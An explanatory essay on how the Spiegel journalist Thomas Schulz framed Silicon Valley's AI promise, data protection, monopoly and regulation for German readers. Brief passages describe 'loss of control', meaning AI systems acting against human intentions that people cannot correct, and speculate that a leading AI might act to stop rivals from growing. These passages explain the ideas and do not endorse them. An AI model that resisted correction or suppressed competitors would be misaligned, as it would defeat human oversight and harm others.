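# How Thomas Schulz framed AI's promise and risks for German readers

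## Who is Thomas Schulz, and what has he written about AI?

Thomas Schulz is a German journalist and author who has written for the news magazine Der Spiegel since 2001 and now works there as chief reporter. He reported from the United States for about a decade, first from New York and then from San Francisco, where he set up the magazine's Silicon Valley office. His books cover Google, high-tech medicine and efforts to lengthen human life. Artificial intelligence (AI) appears throughout this work as one technology among several, alongside smartphones, robots and gene sequencing.

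Schulz described Silicon Valley to a large German readership when its companies were investing heavily in machine learning and Germans were arguing about surveillance and Google. How those readers judged what he described depended partly on framing, the choice of what a report stresses, leaves out and compares. A report can present a driverless car as a way to cut road deaths, the end of the taxi trade, a data collector, or a machine that might do something its makers didn't want. All of these can be true at once, but a reporter still has to decide how much space to give each.

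### From Wall Street to San Francisco

Most public information about Schulz's career comes from organisations that present him as a speaker, so it is flattering, though the dates agree. According to Redner & Perspektiven's *Thomas Schulz*, an agency profile from his California years, he studied political science in Frankfurt, then communication science in Miami on a Fulbright scholarship, and was later a visiting scholar at Harvard with a focus on globalisation. In 2008 he went to New York to cover Wall Street, arriving in time to report on the financial crisis. He moved to San Francisco at the end of 2012.

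Life Summit's *Thomas Schulz*, a later profile from a Berlin event, gives the same sequence and adds his present title. According to the profile, he has also sat on the advisory board of a centre for healthy longevity at Toulouse University Hospital since 2024. This is relevant to his recent work on longevity because he now has a role in the field he writes about.

The two profiles list slightly different prizes. Both include the Henri Nannen Prize, one of the best-known awards in German journalism. Redner & Perspektiven adds the Georg von Holtzbrinck Prize, an award for writing on economics, and the title "Reporter of the Year" from the trade journal medium magazin. Life Summit instead lists a "German Journalism Award" and "Journalist of the Year", which may well be the same honour as "Reporter of the Year", translated differently. The prizes are evidence of his standing among journalists,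 but neither profile gives a year or a winning article, so they don't show whether the juries were rewarding his technology reporting or his work on the banks.

Schulz's Wall Street years influenced his later writing. In *Tomorrowland*, his long cover story on Silicon Valley, Schulz (2015) calls the founders the new "masters of the universe", a label he takes from bankers and hedge fund managers. He came to technology as a business reporter interested in who holds power, and he tends to approach AI with the same interest. The speakers' agency Redner & Perspektiven offers him on five topics: the digital revolution, digitisation, the future, media and Silicon Valley. AI is not on the list, although the profile dates from 2018 at the earliest.

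### The magazine and its readers

Der Spiegel is a Hamburg-based weekly magazine, founded in 1947, that also runs a large news website. It became known for its political investigations and is among the most widely read German-language magazines. Its slogan is "Das deutsche Nachrichten-Magazin" ("The German news magazine").

Der Spiegel is written for a general audience. One issue from July 2016 put the spread of disease-carrying mosquitoes on its cover and also covered Brexit, a supermarket merger, race relations in the United States and the language of cats (Der Spiegel, 2016). Its coverage of technology was mixed. In their note, the editors called digitalisation the theme of the 21st century, then turned to its dangers: two security experts had shown a Spiegel editor how to find the control systems of hotels and shopping centres on the open internet, and how intruders could tamper with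 a waterworks' pumps. The business pages had a warning about driverless cars, an interview with a co-founder of the home-rental company Airbnb and a report on a study of the job opportunities that digitalisation offers. The contents page credits none of these items to Schulz. Regular readers would have seen his articles about founders and engineers alongside colleagues' stories like these, and may have formed a gloomier or brighter view of technology than his articles alone would suggest.

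The magazine also translates some of its work into English, including *Tomorrowland*. The blog Afflictor collects extracts from *Tomorrowland* on its *Thomas Schulz* page.

### His writings in order of date

The earliest relevant title is a 2014 e-book, "Digitale Revolution", whose subtitle translates as "how the internet economy changes our lives". Judging by the subtitle, it was more about internet commerce than AI.

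*Tomorrowland* followed on 4 March 2015. Several Spiegel reporters often share a cover story, but this one carries only Schulz's name, and it is the fullest statement of his views to have appeared in English. He builds it around four men: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the robotics engineer Sebastian Thrun, the investor Peter Thiel and Joe Gebbia of Airbnb. In describing a dinner where Google's Larry Page and other technology leaders gathered around the literary agent John Brockman, the Munich daily Süddeutsche Zeitung mentioned a recent Spiegel cover that had called such people the "Weltregierung", or world government. That was probably the cover for this story. Editors usually write cover lines, so the phrase is weak evidence of how Schulz would have described them.

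Schulz wrote about Postmates, a San Francisco delivery company, at about the same time; his article describes its partnership with Starbucks, announced in March 2015, as a few weeks old. In the passages that Afflictor reproduces, the company has 198 staff in a downtown loft, and its couriers, who are classed as independent contractors, deliver some 70,000 orders a week. The passages don't mention AI, but they show his interest in how an app can organise thousands of people whom the company does not employ.

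Later in 2015, Schulz published "Was Google wirklich will" ("What Google Really Wants"), the book that made his name outside the magazine. According to the Korean speakers' agency Seoul Speakers, it reached number one on the German bestseller list and sold to several foreign markets. Redner & Perspektiven says it covers what Google is working on, how the company organises itself and which political and ethical ideas guide its decisions. Galaxus' sales text for the 2017 edition opens with Google's success and the near-universal daily use of its products, turns to criticism of the company and public uncertainty about the data it collects, and then promotes Schulz's exclusive access to a secretive firm. Such access lets a reporter describe laboratories and motives that outsiders can only guess at, but it also means that much of the material comes from people with an interest in how the company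 is portrayed.

Schulz's "Zukunftsmedizin" ("Future Medicine") appeared in 2018 and "Projekt Lebensverlängerung" ("Project Life Extension") in September 2024. The first book's subtitle is about how Silicon Valley *wants* to defeat diseases and prolong life, while the second's presents a hundred healthy years as *already possible* thanks to research and high-tech medicine. The wording has moved from reporting the companies' ambition towards making a promise, though publishers have a hand in subtitles, so the change shouldn't be given too much weight.

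There is no confirmed article on AI by Schulz from 2023 to 2026, the years in which chatbots and AI agents became everyday tools. This is poor evidence that he stopped writing about the subject, because much of Der Spiegel's recent coverage is behind a paywall. The University of Tübingen's *Mario Krenn on AI in Science and artificial scientists* (2025), for example, mentions a paywall on the magazine's interview with Krenn, a physicist who develops AI systems that propose new experiments. The gap does mean that nobody can determine Schulz's current opinion of AI from the magazine's current coverage. His colleague Schlak wrote its July 2026 article on whether AI might soon improve itself at runaway speed. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) describes researchers working towards software that optimises itself and the hundreds of millions in capital that companies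 are raising for it.

Three older Spiegel titles also lack a confirmed byline and date. "Larry und die Mondfabrik" ("Larry and the Moon Factory") and "Zuckerbergs Zweifel" ("Zuckerberg's Doubts") sound like portraits of the heads of Google and Facebook, and "Sie sind entlassen" ("You're Fired") was a 2016 cover. All three would fit Schulz's beat, but that doesn't establish that he wrote them, and Thomas Schulz is a common name in Germany. *Tomorrowland* can safely be attributed to him because the byline, the subject and the San Francisco posting all match the profiles. His documented views on AI therefore date largely from the mid-2010s.

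### What the words meant

AI meant something narrower then. Schwägerl (2016) describes the field at the time in *Schöne, neue Google-Welt*, an essay for the foreign policy journal Internationale Politik. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had declared his own field "brain-dead" in 2003. By 2016, programs could tell an orange from a parasol seen from above, analyse speech and play computer games at master level without prior instruction. Researchers had stopped trying to load a single computer with knowledge of the whole world and were instead letting machines learn step by step from data. Systems that could hold a conversation on almost any subject, or write software for a day without help, were still years away.

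People in Silicon Valley interpreted these advances through techno-optimism, the view that technology will solve most human problems if it is left free to develop. This view combines a forecast with a political demand, but someone can accept the forecast and reject the demand, for example by expecting AI to cure cancer and still wanting it strictly regulated.

The Californian Ideology combines the two halves. The British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron coined the label in the mid-1990s to criticise the Valley's mix of hippie counterculture, free-market capitalism and faith in machines. Schulz says Silicon Valley later adopted their essay as the basis of its own creed, but he gives no example. Six months after his cover story, Scholz (2015) explained the same term to readers of the weekly der Freitag in *In the Valley of Lies*. Schulz describes the ideology as something the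 founders believe, while Scholz argues that it already governs her readers' lives through their Apple laptops, Facebook accounts and Airbnb holiday flats.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a future point at which accelerating technology transforms human life irreversibly. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was using the word in a similar sense in 1993, but Kurzweil popularized it with a 2005 book. Thrun told Schulz in 2015 that the singularity was "already here", as a process rather than a date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said much the same. Andreas Dengel of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence replied to Altman in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, calling the picture deceptive and warning against the hype. If the singularity can arrive in 2015 and again a decade later, the term doesn't help much in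 distinguishing one forecast from another. Schlak's question about software that improves itself is far easier to test.

A moonshot is a more practical idea. Google uses the word for a very ambitious project with uncertain prospects, such as the driverless car that came out of Google X, the research laboratory Thrun founded. The comparison with the Apollo programme flatters company research by suggesting public purpose and national effort.

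Loss of control and existential risk are two further terms from AI safety, the field that studies how advanced systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and that people cannot correct them. This can happen without malice, as the physicist Stephen Hawking pointed out in a 2015 online question-and-answer session. Afflictor summed up his point as a warning about "relentless competence", meaning that a very capable machine would pursue a badly chosen goal very well. Existential risk covers only outcomes as bad as human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, but it includes any cause, from asteroids to engineered diseases. Readers of German texts from the period can misread *Kontrollverlust*, literally "loss of control", because writers also used it for citizens losing control of their personal data.

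### Germany after Snowden

People had that second meaning in mind. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed documents on the agency's worldwide surveillance, including its use of data from American internet companies. Der Spiegel was among the outlets that worked with the documents, and in October 2013 it reported that American intelligence had apparently targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. The affair raised a long-standing concern in Germany about data protection, meaning the legal and social limits on collecting and using personal information. In 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court had derived from the constitution a right of citizens to decide how their data is used.

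At the same time, some German publishers were fighting Google over copyright and what they saw as abuse of its dominant market position, while their own publications reported on the conflict. In April 2014 Mathias Döpfner, head of the publishing house Axel Springer, wrote in an open letter that his company was afraid of Google. That November, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution that raised the possibility of separating search engines from other commercial services.

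In the weekly Die Zeit at the end of 2014, the American media historian Fred Turner (2014) asked why Uber's founders cared so little about European taxis. He argued that the pursuit of profit alone could not explain it and pointed to Silicon Valley's hyper-individualist culture, with its old dream of replacing worn-out politics with a harmonious state of mind. Schulz made much of the same diagnosis in his cover story less than three months later.

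Schulz also told his readers that society was undergoing a transformation on the scale of industrialisation. He said this change was not about their two main worries, "intelligence services and Edward Snowden" and what Google was doing with their data. This was unexpected, because Germans had been arguing about surveillance for almost two years, and Schulz was asking them to treat that debate as a side issue.

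Other German-language writers discussed the two together. Schwägerl recounts that Jared Cohen, the founder of Google's policy unit Google Ideas, told an audience in Berlin in late 2015 that Google's AI would one day detect a new terrorist movement at the earliest possible stage, for instance by analysing movement patterns, political statements and social networks. Someone asked whether the company would then keep the knowledge to itself and pull out its own staff, tell the American government, alert the United Nations, or publish it. Cohen was pressed more than once but gave no clear answer, saying only that Google was by no means just an American company.

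## How did he set Silicon Valley's promise against European doubts?

Schulz (2015) opens *Tomorrowland: How Silicon Valley Shapes Our Future* with an unflattering sketch of Travis Kalanick, then head of the ride-hailing company Uber. Kalanick insults his competitors, mocks his own customers and thinks politicians are incompetent. A few lines later, Schulz calls Uber a good product, then corrects himself and calls it a great one. In much of the article, he finds the people alarming and the products excellent, without using either judgement to dismiss the other.

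### A few hundred people and an avalanche

Early on, Schulz compares digital technology with industrialisation. He argues that it is changing the whole of society, as mass production did, but faster. His examples are the iPhone, which was then seven years old; driverless cars, which had gone from fantasy to something that no longer amazed anyone; and the algorithms that controlled about 70 percent of American stock trading.

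Comparing Silicon Valley to the steam engine favours Silicon Valley, because it makes opponents look like coachmen. Schulz asks whether blocking Uber is as silly as trying to save the horse-drawn wagon was a century ago, and he leaves the question open. But he later quotes Brian Chesky of Airbnb, who uses much the same image to complain about governments, recalling rules that kept early cars off the road because they would disturb the horses. Schulz mentions the factory and oil barons, but not the factory laws, trade unions and, in Germany, state health insurance that industrialisation also led to.

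Schulz says this transformation differs from the last one because "just a few hundred people" are driving it. He doesn't explain the number, and he adds that countless programmers and engineers support them. In Die Zeit a few weeks earlier, Turner had started with Silicon Valley as a region instead. He cited the political scientist AnnaLee Saxenian's argument that technology industries had succeeded elsewhere in the United States, but nowhere as productively and stably as there.

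Schulz's claim that a few hundred people decide where technology goes is also hard to reconcile with his image of progress as an avalanche that starts as a snowball and that nobody can avoid. If they really do decide, technology's course is less inevitable than he suggests. It would matter less who these people are if the course were inevitable. He probably used the claim to give politicians someone to argue with and the avalanche to make German readers pay attention.

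### Faith in technology

Schulz describes what unites this elite as a religion. He writes that Wall Street's religion was money, while people in Silicon Valley believe in technology's power to change humanity for the better as firmly as pious Hindus believe in reincarnation. He uses religious language throughout, writing of a crusade, a prophet, a "redemption fantasy" and a yearly pilgrimage to the Burning Man festival in the Nevada desert.

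Calling something a faith usually implies that there is little evidence for it, but Schulz also says that the companies' aims are "often realistic", because globalisation and digitalisation together let a young firm reach the whole world. The two judgements are compatible. Uber's plan to operate in hundreds of cities was realistic, since it had already reached more than 260, but people had to take it on faith that the world would be better for it. Schulz is less reliable on where the faith came from, because he lists Noam Chomsky, a left-wing critic of capitalism, beside Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek as an inspiration for the Valley's libertarians.

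Watching America's *Silicon Valley* (2014), a translated press commentary from the previous summer, conceded that California's engineers had seldom worked against the public interest. Scholz was harsher and saw the same industry rebuilding every area of people's lives. Schulz's view is close to Scholz's on the scale of the change and to the commentary's on the motives behind it.

### Kurzweil and the year 2029

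Four portraits take up most of the article. Schulz labels Kurzweil the prophet, Thrun the engineer, Thiel the ideologue and Gebbia the conqueror. He uses only men to explain Silicon Valley, although he remarks that it is a masculine world and asks whether a global vision can be so one-sided.

Kurzweil was 67 and a director of engineering at Google, with 19 honorary doctorates and dozens of patents. Schulz credits him with inventing the flatbed scanner and the first text-to-speech synthesizer, and is slightly reminded of Woody Allen by him. Kurzweil has concluded that by 2029 computers will be able to do everything humans can, only better. He also has a personal reason to want such advances early, because he hopes to survive until technology can extend life indefinitely. To that end, he swallows 150 pills every day and injects further supplements.

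The argument for the forecast starts with computer chips, whose power, by Moore's Law, doubles roughly every two years. Schulz says that a processor from 2014 is 32 million times as powerful as Intel's first, from 1971. Doubling every two years for those 43 years would give a factor of only about three million, and reaching 32 million requires a doubling about every 21 months. Faster chips speed up work on networks, robots, drugs and biotechnology, and these fields speed up one another. People underestimate the result because they expect progress to be linear. Kurzweil explains that thirty steps of one metre each cover 30 metres, but thirty steps that double in length each time cover about a billion metres.

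None of this explains why the year should be 2029. Schulz says that faster computers are only a prerequisite, and the portrait never connects a given amount of computing power to a given human ability. The date therefore rests largely on Kurzweil's record. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat humans at chess within eight years, and one did in 1997. When only a few hundred academics could use the internet, he said it would change the world, and he also foresaw "cybernetic chauffeurs". Schulz notes that Kurzweil has not always been right but describes only his successes, so readers can't work out how good a forecaster he is. The portrait includes no AI researcher who disputes the date. Schulz concedes that the singularity may sound like a "pre-pubescent fantasy" and answers that nearly everyone in the Valley believes in some version of it, but this shows what people there believe,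 not whether they are right.

In late 2026, with three years to go, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They can't yet do everything that people can, but the forecast looks much less eccentric than when Schulz reported it. He deserves some credit for presenting it to general readers without sneering.

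The portrait ends at Singularity University, which Kurzweil founded with partners and seed money from Google. Managers there learn to plan companies that will reach a billion people within ten years. Schulz writes that everyone who gets online becomes a potential customer and a potential adherent to the faith.

### "You make me afraid"

Thrun, who grew up in Germany and studied in Bonn, could have explained Silicon Valley and Europe to each other. He once listed 20 areas in which he might change people's lives and put traffic safety first because, he says, driver error kills 1.2 million people a year. That is roughly the number of road deaths worldwide from all causes. Schulz then writes that the driverless car "has taken care of that item", leaving 19 more, although Google was still testing the car in 2015. Schulz may have meant the line wryly, but nothing around it suggests so.

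Early in 2014 Thrun spoke at a dinner with Joachim Gauck, then Germany's president. He presented his vision of the future and described Google Glass, a computer worn as glasses, as an example of AI that can augment the brain. Afterwards Gauck told him, "Mr. Thrun, you make me afraid."

Schulz writes that Thrun understands this view and its historical background, but doesn't say what that background is. Gauck had been a pastor in East Germany and later ran the archive of the Stasi, the secret police that had kept files on millions of citizens. A guest was now recommending a device to him that put a camera on people's faces. The story seems to come from Thrun, and there is no sign that Schulz asked Gauck what exactly had frightened him.

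Schulz also includes Thrun's reply. Thrun wants the debate to focus more on opportunities because he thinks nobody can stop technology from advancing. He says that optimists, not naysayers, will change the world, and that they "will also amass more wealth and power" as a result. Gauck might have given that as his reason for being afraid, but Schulz doesn't comment on it and moves on to whether people can learn Thrun's attitude.

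Gauck's six words are the only objection from a European that Schulz quotes directly. Schulz mentions German courts only because Uber ignored their orders, and the official who gets angry at the company works in Portland, Oregon. Thrun and Thiel were both born in Germany, although Thiel left at age one. German readers therefore heard the case for Silicon Valley partly from Germans who had moved there, with almost nothing from critics in Germany.

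Thiel complains that Silicon Valley promises too little. He tells Schulz that smartphones and social networks are fine, but he misses the dreams of the 1950s and 1960s, when people imagined underwater cities and supersonic transport. He thinks computing has advanced because it largely escaped the rules that hold back medicine and transport. He also defends monopolies.

Schulz is most openly sceptical about Gebbia. He says Airbnb's talk of a fairer world economy sounds a little like an organic label on a product, and may well be just that. But he concludes that Gebbia "genuinely means it", and Gebbia, too, gets the last word in his own portrait, asking why a company shouldn't conquer the world and make it a little better at the same time. Gebbia's sincerity removes the suspicion that he is lying, but it gives no reassurance to someone who fears that the founders are mistaken or simply too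 powerful.

### The novelist's case

After the portraits, Schulz turns to the American novelist Dave Eggers, whose novel "The Circle" is about a digital company that absorbs all of life. He calls its world "sheer hell". People enter it voluntarily, politics and the state disappear, and the company makes happiness compulsory. Schulz asks whether Eggers is right but gives no direct answer.

Schulz sees dangers to the freedom of the individual, including the freedom not to be hyper-effective, the right to community and the right not to do something just because it is possible. The benefits he sees are fewer deaths on the roads and from cancer. He takes both sides seriously but supports them unequally. He illustrates the optimists' case with laboratories, millions of customers and a working car, and the pessimists' case with a work of fiction. Snowden's documents would have supplied a real example,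 but Schulz had said near the start that the story wasn't about them.

Schulz then calls for a political answer that guards against both euphoria and panic. His last quotation comes from Barack Obama. Speaking about European competitors, Obama boasted that American companies had "owned the Internet" and had perfected it in ways that others couldn't match. Schulz concludes that the men of Silicon Valley need not fear stricter regulation under this president. The article leaves Europe's doubts unanswered, since the only government that could easily act on them sides with the companies.

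### Medicine, his strongest case

The Kurzweil portrait mentions in passing that Google and a dozen other companies are looking for a cure for cancer, and the Thrun portrait goes into detail. A group at Google X decided that the best way to defeat cancer was to find tumours very early, when surgeons can remove them more easily. Schulz mentions a camera in the shower that would scan the skin every day, and nanoparticles in the blood that would detect cancer cells. This is a better argument for the promise than cheap taxis or holiday flats, because people can want it without sharing the Californian Ideology. The argument still needs testing, because screening also turns up harmless growths and raises false alarms, and a daily scan would raise a lot of them.

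He returned to the subject that November in DW's *Google co-founders' personal take on biotech* (2015), an interview with Germany's international broadcaster. Google's most exciting development, he said, was a pill full of nanoparticles. It would take measurements inside the body for a device on the wrist to read, and might warn people of a coming stroke. He also described a contact lens that would measure the blood sugar of diabetics without a needle. (Google's sister company Verily gave up on the lens in 2018, because glucose in tears turned out to be a poor guide to glucose in blood.)

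In the same interview, Schulz said that a Google medical project had to help a billion people, so the company would not pick an illness that affects only a couple of hundred thousand. That rule makes sense for a search engine, but it leaves out everyone with a rare disease. Schulz insisted that the founders were serious about changing the world and that this was "not a PR thing". He then added a sharper objection than any he allows Gauck: "According to what Larry Page thinks is important."

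Schulz's *Zukunftsmedizin* (2018) has a chapter on AI, "Maschinen-Medizin" ("Machine Medicine"). His introduction describes software that searches for new combinations of drug ingredients, compares a patient's history with those of thousands of others, recognises genetic disorders from a face and analyses tumour scans. He expects such systems to assist doctors in more and more areas and soon to take over some of their tasks entirely. He calls AI "die neue Wunderwaffe" ("the new wonder weapon") while summarising the technology companies' reasoning, so the enthusiasm is partly theirs.

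He gives the dangers one sentence there. He writes that some people already warn about the misuse of data or the superior power of machines, but that the hopes clearly outweigh this, if only because computerisation has always made everything cheaper and more efficient. The argument is weak because lower costs would not answer either warning. It also conflicts with his next sentence, where he calls constantly rising health costs the most pressing structural problem of ageing societies, even though hospitals had been using computers for decades by then.

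In 2018 Schulz writes, "Der Fortschritt ist nicht aufzuhalten, und das ist gut so" ("Progress cannot be stopped, and that is a good thing"). Three years earlier, Thrun had said that nobody could stop the advance of technology, and Schulz had described a transformation that nobody could avoid, but he had not called it welcome. He now also adopts Kurzweil's mathematics. He retells the legend of the chessboard, in which one grain of rice is placed on the first square and the number doubles on each square after it, and reports that many scientists think progress has reached the second half of the board, where the numbers become enormous. Kurzweil had popularised that image in the 1990s.

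Even so, the book raises many doubts, mostly about who will benefit. Schulz asks whether health will become a status symbol and who may decide on changes to the human germline. He fears that the gains could go to a few wealthy people or a handful of American corporations. He quotes Peter Dabrock, then chair of the German Ethics Council, who is surprised that there isn't a more intensive debate. Schulz says he wants to start one, drawing on more than 150 interviews.

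Schulz doesn't test the promise. He says the book isn't about exactly which technologies will work, and he likens people who call it all hype to those who once laughed at Google, Facebook and the first iPhone. But people also laughed at Google Glass, which Google stopped selling to consumers in January 2015. He allows that the changes may take 15 years instead of five and turn out quite differently. In its blurb for the 2019 paperback, the publisher is bolder, promising that many of these dreams will come true in the next few years.

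In his slides for a 2019 hospital talk, Schulz expressed Silicon Valley's promise in money: a billion dollars for detecting cancer with a blood test, 600 million for a universal test for infectious diseases, and 500 million for organs from a 3D printer. These sums reflect investors' hopes. Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, had raised more than 700 million dollars before it collapsed in 2018. Another slide compares venture capital in the United States and Europe. Here Schulz presented Europe as having less money to invest, whereas in 2015 he had presented it as having misgivings.

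Neither the subtitle nor the publisher's description of Schulz's second medical book, *Projekt Lebensverlängerung* (2024), suggests that AI is central to it. The subtitle includes the phrase "was wir selbst dafür tun müssen" ("what we ourselves must do for it"). The description begins with the claim that people can live to a healthy 100 or even 120, and lists Nobel laureates, neurobiologists and nutrition experts among his interviewees. The 2018 book therefore remains the better guide to what he thinks AI can do for patients.

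### Too friendly, or too sinister?

Critics have faulted this work from opposite directions. One reviewer found "Was Google wirklich will" somewhat uncritical, although Schulz had done more than 100 interviews at the company. Those interviews don't show that the book was critical, since they were part of the exclusive access that Galaxus advertises. Summarising the book's argument for DW, Schulz said that Google wants to be the most important company for the next 50 or 100 years and believes it can change society as a whole. That is Google's account of itself, and a reviewer could fairly have wanted more outside perspectives. The remark about Larry Page shows that Schulz could be critical when he chose to.

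The other complaint, made by Kreye (2015) in the Süddeutsche Zeitung on 27 March, was about the imagery of Der Spiegel's "world government" cover. It showed Tim Cook, Travis Kalanick, Sergey Brin, Marissa Mayer and Mark Zuckerberg lined up like characters in a sinister action film. Kreye counted three Jews, a gay man and a blonde, and asked whether these were really the new world conspiracy. He called the prejudice in the image clumsy and hoped it was unintended. The objection was serious because antisemitic propaganda has long used the idea of a secret world government.

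Kreye doesn't name Schulz or his article, but the cover almost certainly belonged to it. Kreye was writing about three weeks after the English version appeared, and Schulz mentions all five people pictured, four as members of the new elite and Mayer as the exception in a world of men.

The English version of the article itself doesn't use the phrase "world government", and Schulz says that the founders "openly admit" what they want, which doesn't suggest a conspiracy. He does write of a "new global elite" with ambitions of taking over the world, and of leaders who all know one another, so the cover exaggerates an idea that is in the article. A caption in the English version also misattributes a quotation, giving Thiel the words "I wanted to be part of the revolution", which the article attributes to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

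Neither Schulz nor Der Spiegel seems to have replied to Kreye in print. Schulz and Kreye had little to argue about on the substance. Kreye, too, saw privatised promises of salvation in Silicon Valley, asked whether anyone could build monopolies and still make the world a better place, and called his own position "euphoric skepticism".

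## What did he say about data protection, monopoly power and regulation?

Data protection takes up only a few sentences of *Tomorrowland*. In the harshest, Schulz writes that Silicon Valley's message "seems to be" that where privacy and data protection stand in the way, "we simply have to develop new values". He quotes nobody saying this, and none of the four men he portrays discusses privacy in the article. He did have some grounds for the claim, because Mark Zuckerberg had said in January 2010 that people were now comfortable sharing more information with more people, and that the social norm had evolved.

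OSNews' *Google CEO Larry Page on privacy issues* quotes Larry Page making a different case. Page says he isn't trying to minimise the issues, but he worries that people will become so anxious about privacy that they miss the benefits. His example is health care, where he thinks regulation has locked the data away. If companies could mine it, he says, "we'd probably save 100,000 lives next year". He offers no calculation for that number. Still, this is a better argument than the one Schulz attributes to the Valley, because Page says that protecting privacy means losing some benefits, without asking anyone to stop valuing it. A German reader who would reject "new values" out of hand would have to think about that.

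Schulz's position is clearer in his remark that the great transformation isn't about what Google does with people's data. He lists data alongside failing newspapers, jobs lost to software and the price of a messaging service, so he probably meant that each is a symptom of something larger. That is defensible as a point about scale, but it doesn't work well for AI, because machines learn from the data. Schwägerl gives the example of GOOG-411, a free telephone directory that Google opened in 2007. Google gave callers business addresses that usually cost a lot, recorded their voices for its learning algorithms, and closed the service once it had enough recordings.

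German privacy campaigners had already focused on data. In *Global Data Acquisition*, Tangens and padeluun (2013) explained why Google's founders and Eric Schmidt were receiving a BigBrotherAward, a German prize for privacy offenders. They criticised the whole company rather than single breaches or clauses in the terms and conditions, arguing that it disregarded European law and used its monopoly to advance the ideology of an all-knowing supercomputer. Schulz also thinks the ideology matters more than any single practice, but he treats data as a side issue.

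The article's most concrete threat to privacy comes in its first lines, where an Uber executive suggests spying on journalists. Schulz uses this to show what sort of company Uber is, but he doesn't mention that Uber keeps records of where its passengers go, which would make such spying easier. He returns to data protection only at the end, when he complains that Barack Obama seems to understand it mainly as defending companies and state institutions against attacks from the internet. The complaint is a good one, because keeping intruders out of a database doesn't limit what its owner may do with it.

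There is little evidence that the Google book went further. The sales text at Galaxus mentions worry about data, but this is a bookseller's summary of other people's unease and doesn't show what Schulz himself thought. His published interview with DW about Google's diagnostic pill doesn't cover who would own the measurements.

In *Zukunftsmedizin* (2018), Schulz expects companies to store and process data from genomes, sensors and home tests, and someone to make money from it. He asks, "Persönliche Daten gegen Gesundheit?" ("Personal data in exchange for health?"), and then moves on to the changing role of doctors.

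He came closer to an answer in a 2025 interview with the market-research magazine NIM Insights, *AI Will Not Replace the Doctor–Patient Relationship, But It Can Improve It*. Asked whether patients were becoming "transparent data donors", he said he was "less worried" at the moment because lawmakers, especially in Germany, had always taken special care over health data. He said the advantages for patients clearly outweighed the risks, and called the electronic patient record an important step forward. He didn't mention that members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had shown in December 2024 how outsiders could get into those records.

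Schulz also describes a "real dilemma" in that interview. There are good reasons to protect patient data strictly, but cancer researchers can't run meaningful analyses without large collections of it, including sequenced genomes. He sees no clear solution. Page raised the same problem, but he blamed the rules for the lost benefits, while Schulz is relaxed about the risks largely because the rules exist.

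### Thiel's good monopoly

In *Tomorrowland*, Schulz reports Peter Thiel's case for monopoly. Thiel co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, paying $500,000 for a tenth of the company. The main point of his book for company founders is that monopolies are good and even desirable. "Creative monopoly means new products that benefit everybody," Thiel argues, whereas "competition means no profit for anybody". He thinks monopolies have a bad reputation only because "competition is an ideology". He advises founders to find a market they can dominate, build a monopoly there and keep it for as long as possible.

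Schulz gives the conclusions but little of the reasoning, which is roughly that firms selling the same thing have to undercut each other until the price barely covers their costs, leaving no money for research or long-term plans. On this argument, a firm without rivals can afford both, and if it reached that position by making something its customers couldn't buy before, it has taken nothing from them. The argument depends on a distinction in the preface to Thiel's *Zero to One* between copying what exists, which takes the world from one to *n* by adding more of the same, and creating something new, which takes it from zero to one.

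Some of this is ordinary economics. A patent is a temporary monopoly that the state grants to give people more reason to invent. But "no profit for anybody" is an exaggeration. In the textbook case, competition removes only the profit above the normal return on capital, and carmakers with a dozen rivals still pay for large research departments.

Thiel's argument is weakest where it moves from creating a monopoly to keeping it. A patent normally expires after 20 years, but Thiel sets no such limit on monopolies. Customers benefit from the new product, but not from having only one supplier, and they lose if the monopolist raises prices or buys up whoever has the next idea. In his preface, Thiel warns that companies that don't invest in developing something really new will become insignificant, whatever they earn today. That would give a monopolist a reason to keep inventing, but only if competitors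 can still enter the market.

Google's position in Germany shows the difficulty. *Fearing Google* (Schneier, 2014) quotes an open letter in which Mathias Döpfner puts Google's share of the German search market at 91.2 percent. Döpfner writes that telling a publisher who dislikes Google to leave its listings is about as realistic as telling an opponent of nuclear power to stop using electricity. He was in dispute with Google and had an interest in sounding helpless. Google had won its share largely by building a better search engine, which makes it a creative monopoly in Thiel's sense, but by 2014 many businesses that depended on it had no alternative.

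Schulz hardly endorses Thiel's argument, since he labels him an ideologue and asks early in the article whether to regulate "before the world falls into the hands of a digital monopoly". But he answers none of it and goes straight on to Joe Gebbia's Airbnb, which he introduces as "the opposite of a monopoly" because it competes with the whole hotel industry.

Airbnb isn't a very good counterexample to Thiel's argument, although it made something new while surrounded by rivals. Thiel could reply that it dominated the market it had created, for nights in strangers' homes, and still didn't report a full-year profit until 2022. Gebbia also tells Schulz that he wants to supply the excursions, the rental car and the food along with the bed, all from one source and "everywhere on the planet", which sounds more like following Thiel's advice than rejecting it.

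Schulz could have given Thiel a better reply, which is that European law allows a company to win a monopoly by being better than everyone else but forbids it to abuse one. Even if Thiel was right about where monopolies come from, that is no argument against rules on what they may do. The European Commission had been investigating Google for suspected abuse since 2010. Six weeks after the cover story, it formally accused Google of favouring its own shopping service in search results, and in 2017 it fined the company €2.42 billion. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

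Schulz also never asks whether AI changes the argument. Schwägerl raised that question a year later. He wrote that monopolies have never lasted long in economic history, but that AI could be the exception, because a system far enough ahead might act to stop others from growing.

### Uber, Airbnb and local law

Schulz writes about regulation most concretely when he describes Uber's and Airbnb's conflicts with city governments. Both companies broke municipal rules. When Portland, Oregon, banned Uber, Travis Kalanick launched the service there anyway, and the head of the city's transport office said, "Apparently they believe they're gods." Airbnb agreed on a joint model project with Portland. In San Francisco, it added lodging taxes to its fees, as the tax authorities had demanded.

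Schulz attributes the difference to the founders' temperaments. Kalanick is aggressive. Gebbia speaks softly, spent nights in the homes of Airbnb's first users to find out what they needed, and says he could never give years of work to something that "didn't have a soul". Schulz may be partly right, but he adds that Airbnb has sought consensus "at least for now". His caution was justified, because in 2016 Airbnb sued San Francisco over a law that would have penalised it for taking bookings for unregistered homes.

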